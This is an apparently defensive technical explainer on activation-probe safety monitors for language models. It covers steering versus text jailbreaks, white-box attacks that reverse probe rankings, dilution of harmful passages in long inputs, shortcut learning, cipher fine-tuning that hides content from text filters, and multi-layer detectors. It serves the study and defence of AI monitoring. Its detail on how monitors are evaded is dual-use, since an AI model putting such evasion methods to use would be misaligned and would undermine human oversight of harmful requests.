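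### Editing activations is not the same as writing text

The distance formula assumes that an attacker can move the activation in any direction. Researchers with white-box access can do this by editing activations while the model runs. A user can only choose tokens, from which the model computes the activations. Changing one token can affect the activations of every later token at every layer, and there may be no text that produces the exact change the attacker wants.

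*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies this gap for activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations to change its behavior. Steering can make a model stop refusing, for example, and researchers sometimes treat this as evidence that a prompt could do the same. The paper examines whether any prompt produces the steered activations.

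Steering almost certainly produces activations that no prompt could produce. A model accepts prompts only up to a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and the points they produce fill almost none of the continuous activation space. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions about how the model's weights are initialized and trained, a steered activation has zero probability of landing exactly on a point that some other prompt produces. This holds for random steering vectors and for the usual kind, the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts. A vector built to force a match at one token fails to match at the next.

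The team also searched for text that would produce matching activations in three small models of roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. The search recovered the original prompts from unedited activations, but it failed at the first token every time when the activations had been steered. The closest text was usually the original prompt, and the model responded to it as it would without steering. When other text did overcome a model's refusals, it produced activations further from the steered ones than the plain request did. Text and steering therefore appear to reach a similar result through different internal processes.

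These results are a good reason not to treat a successful edit as a successful jailbreak, but they are much less reassuring for someone who runs a probe. The theorem rules out a prompt that exactly reproduces a steered activation, and the paper leaves to future work whether a prompt can come close. More importantly, an attacker doesn't need any particular activation. Any point on the harmless side of the boundary will do, and ordinary prompts land there all the time. The attacker needs a text that lands there and also gets a useful harmful answer, and the theorem doesn't establish whether one exists.

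Direct editing therefore shows the worst case, which is how the most damaging change of a given size would affect the score. If no edit up to that size gets past the probe, no text that moves the activation by the same distance or less will either. If an edit does get past the probe, that doesn't predict a jailbreak, because text with the same effect may be hard to find or may not exist. Text can also move an activation further than the size limit. A single typo can turn an activation by 43 degrees, which moves it by 73% of its length, far more than most tests of direct editing allow.

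Text attacks on probes have succeeded in experiments. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* found in December 2024 that optimised inputs defeated a wide range of activation-based defences while the harmful behaviour persisted.

### Fujitsu's white-box test

*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, November 2026), an audit by Fujitsu researchers, contains the most detailed recent test of direct editing. The researchers tested probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-12B. They used three random seeds for each of the first three models and one for Gemma, for ten configurations in total. The requests came from a scenario that varies whether a request looks like part of an evaluation.

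The score under attack is one probe's estimate of the probability that the request is harmful, minus another probe's estimate of the probability that the model will refuse. For each of 200 requests, the team searched for a change to the activations that would push the score toward the wrong label. The change to each token's activation could be at most 10% of that activation's length. This limit is generous, since the boundary in the worked example above was only 3% away.

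AUROC fell to between 0.000 and 0.002 in all ten configurations, an almost complete reversal of the ranking. When the allowance was raised to 30%, it was 0.000 in all ten. The harm probe alone did little better, with an AUROC of at most 0.07 at the smaller allowance. Three of the ten harm probes were small neural networks and the other seven were linear, so the failure wasn't limited to linear probes.

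The changes also worked against probes they weren't designed for. Six configurations had a second harm probe of a different type at the same layer, and changes made against the original probe lowered the second probe's AUROC by 26.8 to 49.6 percentage points. Neural network probes lost about as much as the original linear probes, while logistic regression probes lost about two-thirds as much. Keeping a probe's weights secret may therefore give limited protection if an attacker can build another probe on the same layer, although the audit didn't test an attacker without the original probe's weights.

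Still, the result is less dramatic than it looks. Before the attack, the ten scores had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.70, and six of them were below 0.5, worse than guessing. The second probes also started close to chance. A developer would never deploy detectors this weak, and the test doesn't show how far a good one would fall. (The audit's main comparison gives one of the same configurations an AUROC of 0.923, but it calculates the score differently.)

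The model's answers stayed the same only because the team altered the copy of the activations that went to the probes and left the model's own computation alone. The unchanged answers are therefore no evidence that a model would still give a harmful answer if it had to work with the altered activations.

Li and colleagues describe a similar threat. Their attacker must know both probes' weights and control the numbers the probes receive, and they explicitly exclude text attacks. They also chose the search strength after fixing the audit plan. An earlier test with a shorter search, averaged over all the audit's scenarios, reduced AUROC by only 7.2 points, compared with 50.6 in the final test. The two tests differ in more than search length, but the gap suggests that surviving a weak attack is little evidence that a probe is robust.

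### Recognising a harmful request and predicting a harmful answer

The Fujitsu audit mainly examines whether a probe that recognises harmful requests can also predict what the model will do. When Llama declined a request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, a probe for harmful requests gave a score of 0.998 and a probe for unsafe answers gave 0.069.

In the original comparison, the best probes scored 0.018 AUROC higher than the best separate safety classifier at recognising harmful requests and 0.010 lower at predicting unsafe answers. The team chose both the probes and the classifiers after seeing the results, so neither difference means much. The comparison was also flawed because numbers in the prompts correlated with the labels and some requests appeared in both the training and the test data.

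In a follow-up study, the team fixed these problems and trained new linear probes directly on whether the model's answer was unsafe. The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

| Model | Unsafe answers per 1,000 requests | AUROC, all requests | AUROC, harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 | 0.889 | 0.850 |
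| Mistral-7B | 174 | 0.899 | 0.810 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 0.938 | 0.898 |

The last column is the most informative because it shows how well the probes separate harmful requests the model answers from those it refuses. They did so fairly well, although a probe that recognised only harmful requests would have little basis for telling the two apart. The activations therefore carry information about the coming answer as well as the request. But the labels come from a panel of AI judges, and for three of the four models they include only about 50 unsafe answers. The white-box test covered the older probes but not these newer ones, so the newer probes' resistance to attack is unknown.

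Good prediction also doesn't show whether the model uses the directions that the probes read. The audit compared three methods of estimating how strongly the older probes' directions affect the model's behavior on each request. Two closely related methods agreed moderately, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.80. The third had almost no correlation with either of them on any of the four models. Li and colleagues had required a correlation of at least 0.6 between every pair of methods before calling a direction a cause of the behavior, and none of the models met that standard. They note that the cutoff still needs calibration, so it remains unclear whether the models use these directions. A developer therefore can't yet assume that an attacker who lowers a probe's score will also make the model less able to give the harmful answer.

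## Choosing training data and combining scores over tokens

The distances in the last section are for a single activation, but a long conversation has thousands. A probe that scores every token needs a pooling rule to combine the scores into one decision. With a poor rule, the probe can miss a short harmful passage in a long document, or flag a long harmless one because of one odd word. The training data matter just as much, because they determine which tokens get high scores.

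### How averaging hides a short harmful passage

Suppose a system flags any input with a pooled score above 0. A harmful input has 10,000 tokens, of which 20 in a row score +6 and the other 9,980 score −1. The mean over all tokens is (20 × 6 − 9,980) / 10,000 ≈ −0.99, so a system that pools by taking the mean misses the input. The highest average over any 10 consecutive tokens is +6, so a system that uses that score flags it.

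A harmless input of the same length might have one token that scores +6 by accident, while the rest score −1. The table compares five pooling rules on the two inputs, where s_j is the score of token j and n is the number of tokens. The exponential average uses α = 0.5, and the rolling window has width w = 10.

| Pooling rule | Pooled score | Harmful input | Harmless input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s_1 + … + s_n) / n | −0.99 | −1.00 |
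| Maximum | highest s_j | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Exponential average | highest r_j, where r_j = α s_j + (1 − α) r_(j−1) | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Rolling window | highest (s_j + … + s_(j+w−1)) / w | 6.0 | −0.3 |
| Attention | a_1 s_1 + … + a_n s_n, where a_j = exp(m_j) / (exp(m_1) + … + exp(m_n)) | 3.8 | −0.3 |

The mean misses the harmful input, and the maximum flags the harmless one. The exponential average, which Cunningham and colleagues used in their comparison of detectors that need little compute, halves the influence of older tokens at every step. The newest token therefore counts for half of the score and can cause a false alarm by itself. The rolling window classifies both inputs correctly because one stray token makes up only a tenth of the window.

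In attention pooling, m_j is a second learned score that sets how much token j counts. The table uses m_j = s_j, a version McKenzie and colleagues call a softmax probe. This probe also classifies both inputs correctly, but every token keeps some weight, so enough harmless text can outweigh the harmful passage. If the harmful input grows to 900,000 tokens and still has only 20 harmful ones, the attention score falls from 3.8 to −0.83 and the system misses it, while the rolling-window score stays at 6.

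### Why a maximum causes false alarms on long inputs

A rule that takes the highest score gives a long input more chances to be flagged by accident. Suppose each harmless window of 10 tokens has a probability q of scoring above the threshold. If an input has k separate windows and their scores are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q, the chance that a harmless window crosses the threshold, is 1 in 10,000, a harmless input of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance rises to 63% at 100,000 tokens and to more than 99.9% at 900,000. To get back to 1% at 900,000 tokens, the developer would have to raise the threshold until only about one harmless window in 9 million crossed it, and the system would then miss harmful passages with lower scores. These figures assume that windows are independent, but real documents tend to stay on one subject.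 False alarms therefore fall mostly on long documents about worrying subjects, such as a security team's incident reports, rather than subjects like cookery.

Alfano and colleagues measured false positive rates on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest of which had about a million tokens. They had set each threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in their validation data, which were more difficult than the coding sessions. An attention probe flagged 1.62% of the coding sessions, and their own recurrent probe flagged 0.56%. The recurrent probe did clearly better on sessions of more than 128,000 tokens.

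Averaging scores over a short window before taking the maximum reduces false alarms caused by a single high-scoring token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a linear probe that uses this averaging in both training and deployment, so it learns to detect several suspicious tokens in a row. With a window of 16 tokens, one token with an unusually high score adds only a sixteenth of that score to the average.

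### Labelling whole conversations or single passages

Developers usually have one label for a whole exchange, but the probe has to score each token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. If every token gets its conversation's label, the shared paragraph is labeled harmful in one training example and harmless in the other. Its activations are identical in both, so the probe can't fit both labels.

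The training method in *Constitutional Classifiers++* deals with this by weighting the windows. If z_j is the average score of the window that ends at token j, the loss for a conversation with label y is

loss = Σ a_j L(z_j, y), where a_j is proportional to exp(z_j / τ)

L is the logistic loss from the first section, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest-scoring windows. In a harmful conversation, the probe can give the opening windows low scores with little penalty, because those windows get little weight. In a harmless conversation, a window that the probe wrongly scores high gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty. This suits a system that stops an answer at the first flag, because a single false flag is enough to cut off a harmless answer.

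A more expensive solution is to label each passage separately. Alfano and colleagues had a language model split recorded agent sessions into requests, actions and explanations, and label each one. They trained pairs of otherwise identical probes, one with these labels and one with a single label per session, and compared them using a version of AUROC restricted to false-positive rates below 10%. In a typical pair, the probe trained on passages scored 0.900 at finding harmful requests and 0.863 at finding harmful assistance, compared with 0.641 and 0.614 for the probe trained on whole sessions. But the probe trained on whole sessions was slightly better at deciding whether a session contained any harm, scoring 0.958 compared with 0.947. A developer who only wants to send suspicious sessions for review may therefore not need passage labels, but one who wants to interrupt the harmful part and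 let the rest continue probably does.

The origin of the examples also matters. Alfano and colleagues' main probe, at its stricter threshold, caught 92.1% of the harmful sessions from their automated generator and 72.7% of those from real deployments. Testing on synthetic data alone would have greatly overstated the probe's performance. Performance was still improving at about a million labelled passages, so more data would probably have helped.

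### Google's study of cyber misuse

The most detailed comparison of pooling rules is the January 2026 study by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025). The probes read activations from halfway through the model and judged only the input. They tested how well a probe trained on short prompts works on the other kinds of input a public service receives.

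The training set had about 3,200 prompts. None were long, and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns. The team used separate validation data, made up of short attacks and short ordinary prompts, to choose the threshold and the best of 100 training runs for each design. They then tested the probes on nine sets of new prompts. Four of these sets were of kinds absent from both training and validation:

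- long harmless inputs, which combine an ordinary coding question with so much code that they average more than 900,000 tokens
- long attacks, which place a harmful request in a similar mass of code
- known jailbreaks, made by applying published methods to the short attacks
- attacks that another model had rewritten, with a check that the answers were still harmful

Even the familiar kinds of test prompts differed from the training data. For example, the ordinary training prompts came from one Google product and the ordinary test prompts from another. The test also used only coding prompts, while the validation data had none. This makes the study more realistic than one that randomly splits a single collection of prompts.

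To rank the designs, the team combined all the errors into one number. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks have a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless prompts about cybersecurity have a weight of 2. The published totals match a calculation that first averages the error rates within each group:

weighted error = (50 × F_ordinary + 5 × M + 2 × F_security) / 57

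For the probe the team selected for further experiments, the averages are about 0.97%, 16.5% and 9.1%, which give 2.6%. The table shows the main results in percent.

| Detector | Long harmless inputs flagged | Harmless multi-turn security chats flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
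| Linear, mean | 0.5 | 8.20 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 70.48 | 47.56 | 6.18 |
| Linear, exponential average | 13.55 | 75.41 | 1.73 | 5.41 | 2.95 | 14.15 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 0.0 | 3.28 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 2.40 | 43.39 | 3.53 |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 1.17 | 4.92 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 3.33 | 35.50 | 2.38 |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 43.97 | 70.49 | 0.0 | 2.70 | 0.8 | 3.94 | 21.93 |
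| Rolling-window attention (selected) | 1.23 | 11.48 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 2.41 | 42.46 | 2.64 |
| Best design from automated search | 1.72 | 6.56 | 4.76 | 32.05 | 11.28 | 27.61 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 0.7 | 19.67 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 8.74 | 20.65 | 2.04 |

The selected probe computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and takes the highest result. The rows labelled "attention", "maximum" and "rolling-window" first pass each activation through a small neural network and use several sets of learned weights, called heads, which can pick out different features. With the maximum rule, each head finds its own highest-scoring token and the probe adds up the results:

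score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Here y_j is the transformed activation of token j, and v_h is the weight vector of head h.

The results on long attacks show the dilution from the earlier example in a real model. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of long ones. The attention probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks, and the selected probe missed 3.03%.

Attention probes can handle long inputs if their training data include them. A probe trained that way missed only 1.34% of the long attacks, but training took 22 times the resources because the stored activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The rolling window probe performs nearly as well when trained on short prompts. Its advantage probably depends on test inputs being longer than the training prompts, since ordinary attention did at least as well on public datasets where the training and test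 texts came from the same source.

The probes that missed the fewest attacks also raised many false alarms. The design that took a maximum over tokens missed none of the long attacks and only 3.94% of the rewritten ones, but it flagged 43.97% of the long harmless inputs. A version trained with the maximum from the start and with 20 heads flagged 82.14%. The exponential average missed few attacks of any kind but flagged three-quarters of the harmless security chats. Each design had its own threshold, so a low miss rate in the table may only mean that the threshold was low.

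The weighted error reduces this problem, but it can be low even when a detector misses many attacks. A detector that never flagged anything would have a weighted error of only 8.8%, about the same as with the exponential average and much lower than with the maximum. The selected probe's weighted error was 2.64%, although it missed 42.46% of the rewritten attacks. Weighting ordinary traffic heavily makes sense because attacks are rare, but someone choosing a detector also needs to see the miss rates.

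The weights also affect the probe itself, because the team used them to set its threshold. In an earlier version of the study, a missed attack had a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weight, the selected design flagged only 0.37% of long harmless inputs but missed 69.61% of the rewritten attacks. The team increased the weight because of the high miss rates.

The selected probe missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged the same inputs as text, missed 8.74%. The probe also cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. It did worse on rewritten attacks, missing 42.46% while Flash missed 20.65%. Combining the two in a cascade gave a lower weighted error than either alone, although the uncertainty was large. The study is good evidence for pooling over short windows or single tokens with trained heads, but the differences among the three best new probe designs weren't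 statistically significant, so the evidence for any particular design is weak.

One of those designs came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It tried about 2,500 designs and independently arrived at a form of maximum pooling. The search used some long inputs to score the designs, so the comparison slightly favours its results on long inputs.

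Each rewritten attack in the final test set was a single attempt made without feedback from the detector, so the test was weaker than the study's term "adaptive red teaming" suggests. The team had first tried letting the attacking model learn from its failures, but this worked no better than repeating the first attempt. The selected probe still missed more than four in ten of the attacks in the final set. Kramár and colleagues do not claim significant protection against adaptive attacks, and they cite other research suggesting that such protection may be impossible. Better pooling solves the problem of length, which is valuable in a public service, but an attacker who can change the text can still lower the scores of the harmful tokens.

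### Shortcut learning

A probe takes a shortcut when it learns a feature that correlates with harm in the training data instead of learning harm itself. For instance, if most training examples about toxins are harmful, the probe will give the names of toxins high scores. It then does well on similar test data but flags a toxicologist's ordinary questions and misses harmful requests phrased in unfamiliar words. Using the maximum token score as the overall score makes the false alarms worse, because one or two such words can determine the result.

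Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes rely on shortcuts, using seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained each probe to separate harmful questions from everyday instructions, using the last token's activation at the last layer. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out examples from the same datasets. On two other collections of harmful requests, the same probes recognised only between 0% and 43.4% of the requests as harmful.

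A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original datasets, and usually more than 95%. High accuracy on these datasets is therefore no evidence that the probes detected anything beyond wording, though this result doesn't prove that they used the same words.

In the next, more convincing experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless but kept the form of the sentence, so a question about how to make a weapon became one about how to make bread. A probe for harm should score these requests low, but in the tests on three of the models, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless requests to change their form, most of the false alarms disappeared, and accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned to recognize the form of questions in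 harmful-prompt datasets.

They had also learned to react to alarming words, and flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which Schwarz also used. Schwarz's probes flagged very few XSTest prompts but blocked most of the harmless twins. The two sets of probes had different weaknesses because they used different data, layers and ways of combining token scores. A good result on one test for shortcuts is therefore weak evidence that a probe will do well on the others.

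Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learn superficial patterns rather than the meaning of harm. This is fair for the probes they trained but too strong for the method in general. The harmless examples in their training sets were rarely about dangerous subjects or phrased like the harmful ones, so the probes could rely on topic or wording with almost no penalty. The matched pairs in Schwarz's study showed that training on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones can make a probe much better at telling the two apart. Such examples help but don't solve the problem, since Google's training data included them and its probes still missed many rewritten attacks.

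### Training a probe to require sustained evidence

Another approach changes the training objective so that isolated words have less influence. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) do this in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* for the sliding-window probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They observed that the probe still raised false alarms on harmless biology even though its training data contained many harmless examples from biology. They attribute this partly to the weighted loss, which lets a few high-scoring windows dominate.

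Their new objective has two changes. During training, the score of a conversation is the average of its eight highest windows of 16 tokens, instead of a weighted combination dominated by the highest. The other change is a penalty on uneven scores in harmless conversations:

V = Σ p_j (z_j − μ)² / Σ p_j

loss = L(S, y) + λ(1 − y)V

Here z_j is the average score of window j, and S is the average of the eight highest. The weight p_j is larger for windows with higher scores, and μ is the average of all window scores under these weights. V is therefore large when a few windows stand out. The factor (1 − y) removes the penalty for harmful conversations, in which a short harmful passage should stand out. The team set λ to 0.01 and found that applying the penalty to every conversation usually made the results worse.

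The requirement for eight windows doesn't on its own guarantee evidence from different parts of the text. A new window starts at every token, so one token with a very high score raises the average of all 16 windows that contain it and can fill the eight places by itself. The rule still gave good results in experiments, especially in biology.

The table shows how much each change contributed on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores use Cunningham and colleagues' variant of AUROC for low false-positive rates, given here in percent.

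| Training objective | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 65.4 | 78.9 |
| Sliding window with penalty | 69.0 | 79.3 |
| Eight highest windows | 78.8 | 81.0 |
| Eight highest windows with penalty | 82.2 | 81.7 |

In biology, the two changes together added 16.8 points. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate reportedly rose by 35.55%, which apparently means percentage points. Ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%, so on that measure alone the two probes look almost the same. In chemistry, the gain was about the size of the variation between training runs.

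The biology figure is an average of two tests. The first combines recorded attacks with ordinary chats. On it, the new probe scored 96.0% and the rolling-window attention probe from Google's study scored 93.4%. In the second, all the conversations are about biology and only some break the rules. The new probe scored 68.3% on this test, the next best 53.5%, and Google's design 19.6%. So a pooling rule that works well when most harmless traffic is on other subjects can do badly when a service has many users in the monitored field.

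The benefit was smaller for short texts. The high-stakes conversations collected by McKenzie and colleagues average about 300 tokens instead of 3,000. On these, the new objective beat the sliding window by about one point or less and sometimes did worse than simpler rules.

He and colleagues also tested directly for shortcuts, using 448 plainly harmless prompts that contain words associated with biological weapons in settings such as crossword clues and translations. All the probes did worse on these prompts than on the main tests. The new probe beat the sliding window by 1.5 points of AUROC on one model and 2.7 on another, a modest improvement for a method designed to address this problem. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier also lost accuracy, so the shortcut isn't unique to probes. The new probe still flagged conversations about a computer game in which the player spreads a disease,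 and the paper reports continuing trouble with long professional discussions full of technical terms.

### Which part of a layer to read

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network called an MLP processes each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. Most probes read the residual stream, but He and colleagues also trained probes on the two outputs before the model adds them to it.

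In chemistry, the MLP outputs were best on all three models, beating the residual stream by 6.6 to 12 points on the same low-false-positive measure. In biology, the attention outputs were best on Llama and Gemma, by 1.5 and 2.4 points over the residual stream, and the MLP outputs were best on Qwen, by 3.6 points. This may be because a small linear probe finds the relevant signal more easily before it is summed with all the earlier outputs in the residual stream. No single choice was best throughout, but a developer who is training a new probe anyway can compare all three with little extra work. The tests used recorded attacks, and it is unknown whether any of the three is harder to attack.

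### Models fine-tuned to read ciphers

Customers who can fine-tune a model can teach it to communicate in code, which defeats a safeguard that reads only plain text. He and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary conversations in five different ciphers, then applied the original model's probe to them unchanged. Before fine-tuning, the model couldn't read the ciphers, and the probe's AUROC on encoded conversations was 61% to 64%. Afterwards it was 97% to 99%, close to the 99.9% for plain text.

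Reading activations has an advantage here because once the model can decode a message, its activations carry much the same information about harm as they do for plain text, and the old probe can use it. Older pooling rules also reached 96% to 99%, so the transfer wasn't specific to the new objective. Probes also transferred across languages. One trained only on English had an AUROC of 99.66% on other languages, compared with 99.74% for one trained on the same amount of multilingual data.

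These tests report only AUROC, so they don't show that the probe would be usable at the low false-positive rates a public service needs. The fine-tuning also taught the models a cipher without training them to lower the probe's score. He and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a largely static threat and that an attacker who optimised against the probe might do better.

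## Reading several layers instead of one

Most of the probes described so far read one layer. Llama-3.3-70B has 80, so a developer could read several and hope that an attacker who lowers the score at one layer can't lower it at the others. How much this helps depends on how the developer combines the layers and on how often probes at different layers miss the same attacks.

### Layers are not independent witnesses

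Each layer adds an update u to the residual stream, so the activation h at one layer becomes h + u at the next. If a changed input moves h by δ, the next activation moves by δ plus any change that δ causes in the update. The attacker's change carries over to the later layer unless the change in the update cancels it. He and colleagues read the separate attention and MLP outputs, but the layers that produce these outputs also take the changed residual stream as input.

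A single change can therefore lower the scores of several probes. For a rough estimate of what a second probe costs an attacker, suppose that two activations each lie a distance m from their probe's boundary, that the two weight vectors are at an angle θ, and that the same change reaches both layers. The shortest change that gets past both probes then has length

m / cos(θ/2)

If the two weight vectors point the same way, the second probe adds no protection. If they are 90 degrees apart, the shortest change that evades both probes is 1.41 times as long as the shortest change that evades one, and at 120 degrees it is twice as long. Evasion is impossible only if the vectors are exactly opposite. Five probes with weight vectors at right angles to one another lengthen the shortest change by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. These figures are only illustrations, because in a real model the direction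 and size of the change also vary between layers, and an attacker who writes text can't choose the change freely.

### One joined score or several detectors

The simplest way to use several layers is to join their activations into one long vector and train a single linear probe on it:

s = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + w_k·h_k + b

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a probe that combines activations from all the model's layers. Versions that read fewer layers missed more recorded jailbreaks. A combined probe can add up weak evidence from many layers, but it has only one decision boundary, so an attacker can evade it by lowering the total score through whichever layers are easiest to manipulate.

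The alternative is to give each layer its own detector and flag the input if any detector fires. The attacker then has to keep every detector's score below its threshold at the same time. In this invented example, the joined probe flags an input if the total score is above 5, and each separate detector flags it if that layer's score is above 2.

| Request | Scores at three layers | Joined probe | Separate detectors |
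|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately suspicious at every layer | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | Flags it (5.4) | Miss it |
| Lowered by an attacker at one layer | −4, 3, 3 | Misses it (2) | Flag it |

Separate detectors do better against the attacker here, but their false alarms add up. If their errors are independent, k detectors that each have a false-positive rate of q have a combined rate of 1 − (1 − q)^k, the same as k windows in a long input. Five detectors at 0.1% each reach almost 0.5%. On the service with 10 million exchanges a day, that is about 50,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. Detectors on all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B would reach 7.7%. To be sure of keeping the combined rate of five detectors within 0.1%, a developer would have to set each one to 0.02%, and each would then miss more harmful requests.

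Real layers make many of the same errors, so the combined rate is usually lower than this formula suggests. If all five detectors flag exactly the same harmless inputs, it stays at 0.1%. Unfortunately, detectors that share their false alarms are also likely to share their misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the standard formula for how often two safeguards both fail on the same input:

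P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If each detector misses 20% of attacks, 4% of attacks get past both when ρ is 0, and 13.6% do when ρ is 0.6. The same formula works for false alarms. If q is 0.1% and the correlation is 0.6, the combined false-positive rate of two detectors is 0.14%, compared with 0.2% without correlation. In this example, correlation lowers the false-positive rate by 0.06 percentage points and recall by almost 10.

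### Voting and learned weights

A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring more than one detector to fire. The table shows the effect for five detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detectors that must fire | False-positive rate if errors are independent | False-positive rate if all err together | Detectors the attacker must silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 1% | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 1% | 4 |
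| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 1% | 3 |

When detectors at several layers vote, each extra vote required to flag an input leaves the attacker one fewer detector to evade, and the attacker can skip the hardest layer. The reduction in false alarms also depends on the detectors making independent errors, which is unlikely because the layers share a residual stream.

Other rules combine the scores themselves. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), which applies probes to image-generating models, describes several. Averaging the layers' probabilities with equal weights needs no further training. A developer can also learn one weight per layer from held-out data, or train a small classifier that takes all the layers' probabilities as input and can learn how they interact. All these rules produce one final score, so the other layers can still outweigh a confident one. For example, if one layer gives a probability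 of 1 and four give 0, the equal-weight average is 0.2.

Learned weights favour the layers that did best on the data used to set the weights, and those layers may not do best on new inputs. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that layer 1 had the highest training AUROC in a Mistral model, but layer 11 generalised better. In a Llama model, a probe at layer 15 flagged every harmless input of an unfamiliar kind. If learned weights concentrate the score on a few layers, an attacker also has fewer layers to affect.

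### SIREN: selecting neurons across layers

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIREN, a detector that uses learned weights to select neurons, which here means the individual numbers in an activation. At each layer, the researchers average the activations over all tokens and train a linear probe on the result, with a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero. SIREN then keeps the neurons with the largest weights until their weights add up to a chosen share of the layer's total, usually 60% to 90%. For Llama-3.2-1B, a 60% share leaves 571 of 32,706 neurons, and a 90% share leaves 4,214.

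The weight of each layer comes from its probe's F1 on validation data. F1 is a score that combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. If F is a layer's score and F_min and F_max are the lowest and highest among the layers, its weight is

α = (F − F_min) / (F_max − F_min)

The best layer therefore gets a weight of 1 and the worst a weight of 0. SIREN multiplies the selected neurons by their layer's weight, joins them into one vector and passes it to a small neural network, which makes the final decision.

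The team compared SIREN with guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to judge whether text is harmful. In each comparison, SIREN and the guard model used the same underlying model. The table shows the average F1 across seven benchmarks, in percent.

| Underlying model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
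| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

On Qwen3-4B, SIREN also has 14 million trainable parameters instead of 4 billion, and it needed about a quarter of the guard models' computation per input. However, the team trained SIREN on the training portions of the same seven benchmarks, which gave it an advantage. It still beat the guard models on a benchmark of reasoning traces that it had not trained on, so familiarity with the data doesn't fully explain its better results.

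How much the extra layers contribute is harder to judge. On Qwen3-4B, the best single-layer probes had an F1 of about 79%, roughly 8 points below SIREN. But those probes were linear and SIREN's final classifier isn't, so part of the gain may come from the more flexible classifier. Replacing the learned layer weights with equal ones lowered performance by only 1.3 points on each of the two models tested, and one benchmark accounted for up to half of that drop.

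Jiao and colleagues show that information from several layers helps on standard benchmarks. They report no adaptive attack on SIREN, so there is no evidence of how it performs against an attacker who knows which neurons it reads. They also do not report recall at a fixed low false-positive rate. SIREN averages over all tokens, which can hide a short harmful passage in a long text.

### Sentinel and its white-box test

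In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues attacked their own multi-layer detector, Sentinel. They used seven open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, but the main accuracy results cover only the six models with up to 8 billion.

To build Sentinel, the team first trained a small neural network probe at every layer, reading the last token of the request, and discarded the layers with low AUROCs. They then recorded how much each remaining probe's output changed under different kinds of rewording. Starting with the most accurate layer, they added another only if its pattern of changes differed enough from those of every layer already chosen. For Llama-3.1-8B, this left layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 out of 32. Finally, they joined the activations from these layers and trained one classifier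 on them, so Sentinel has a single decision boundary and uses the separate probes only to choose its layers.

The selection method relies on layers having different weaknesses, and the team found some evidence that they do. Some kinds of rewording reduced detection mainly in late layers, and others mainly in middle layers. No kind of rewording was detected equally well at every layer.

According to the paper, Sentinel halves the false negatives of the model's own refusals and keeps detection accuracy above 94% under attack, while the accuracy of other methods drops by 32%. The published tables compare Sentinel with the model's own judgement of each prompt. On one benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B missed 18.7% of the harmful prompts and Sentinel missed 10.0%. Sentinel's average accuracy over the paper's three adversarial robustness benchmarks is 92.7% to 96.8%, depending on the model. These averages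 come from a static replay, because all three benchmarks are recorded collections, two of prompts written to get past other systems and one of real-world prompts. The paper also claims accuracy above 94% against white-box attacks adapted to Sentinel, but its adaptive test reports only how often the attack succeeded.

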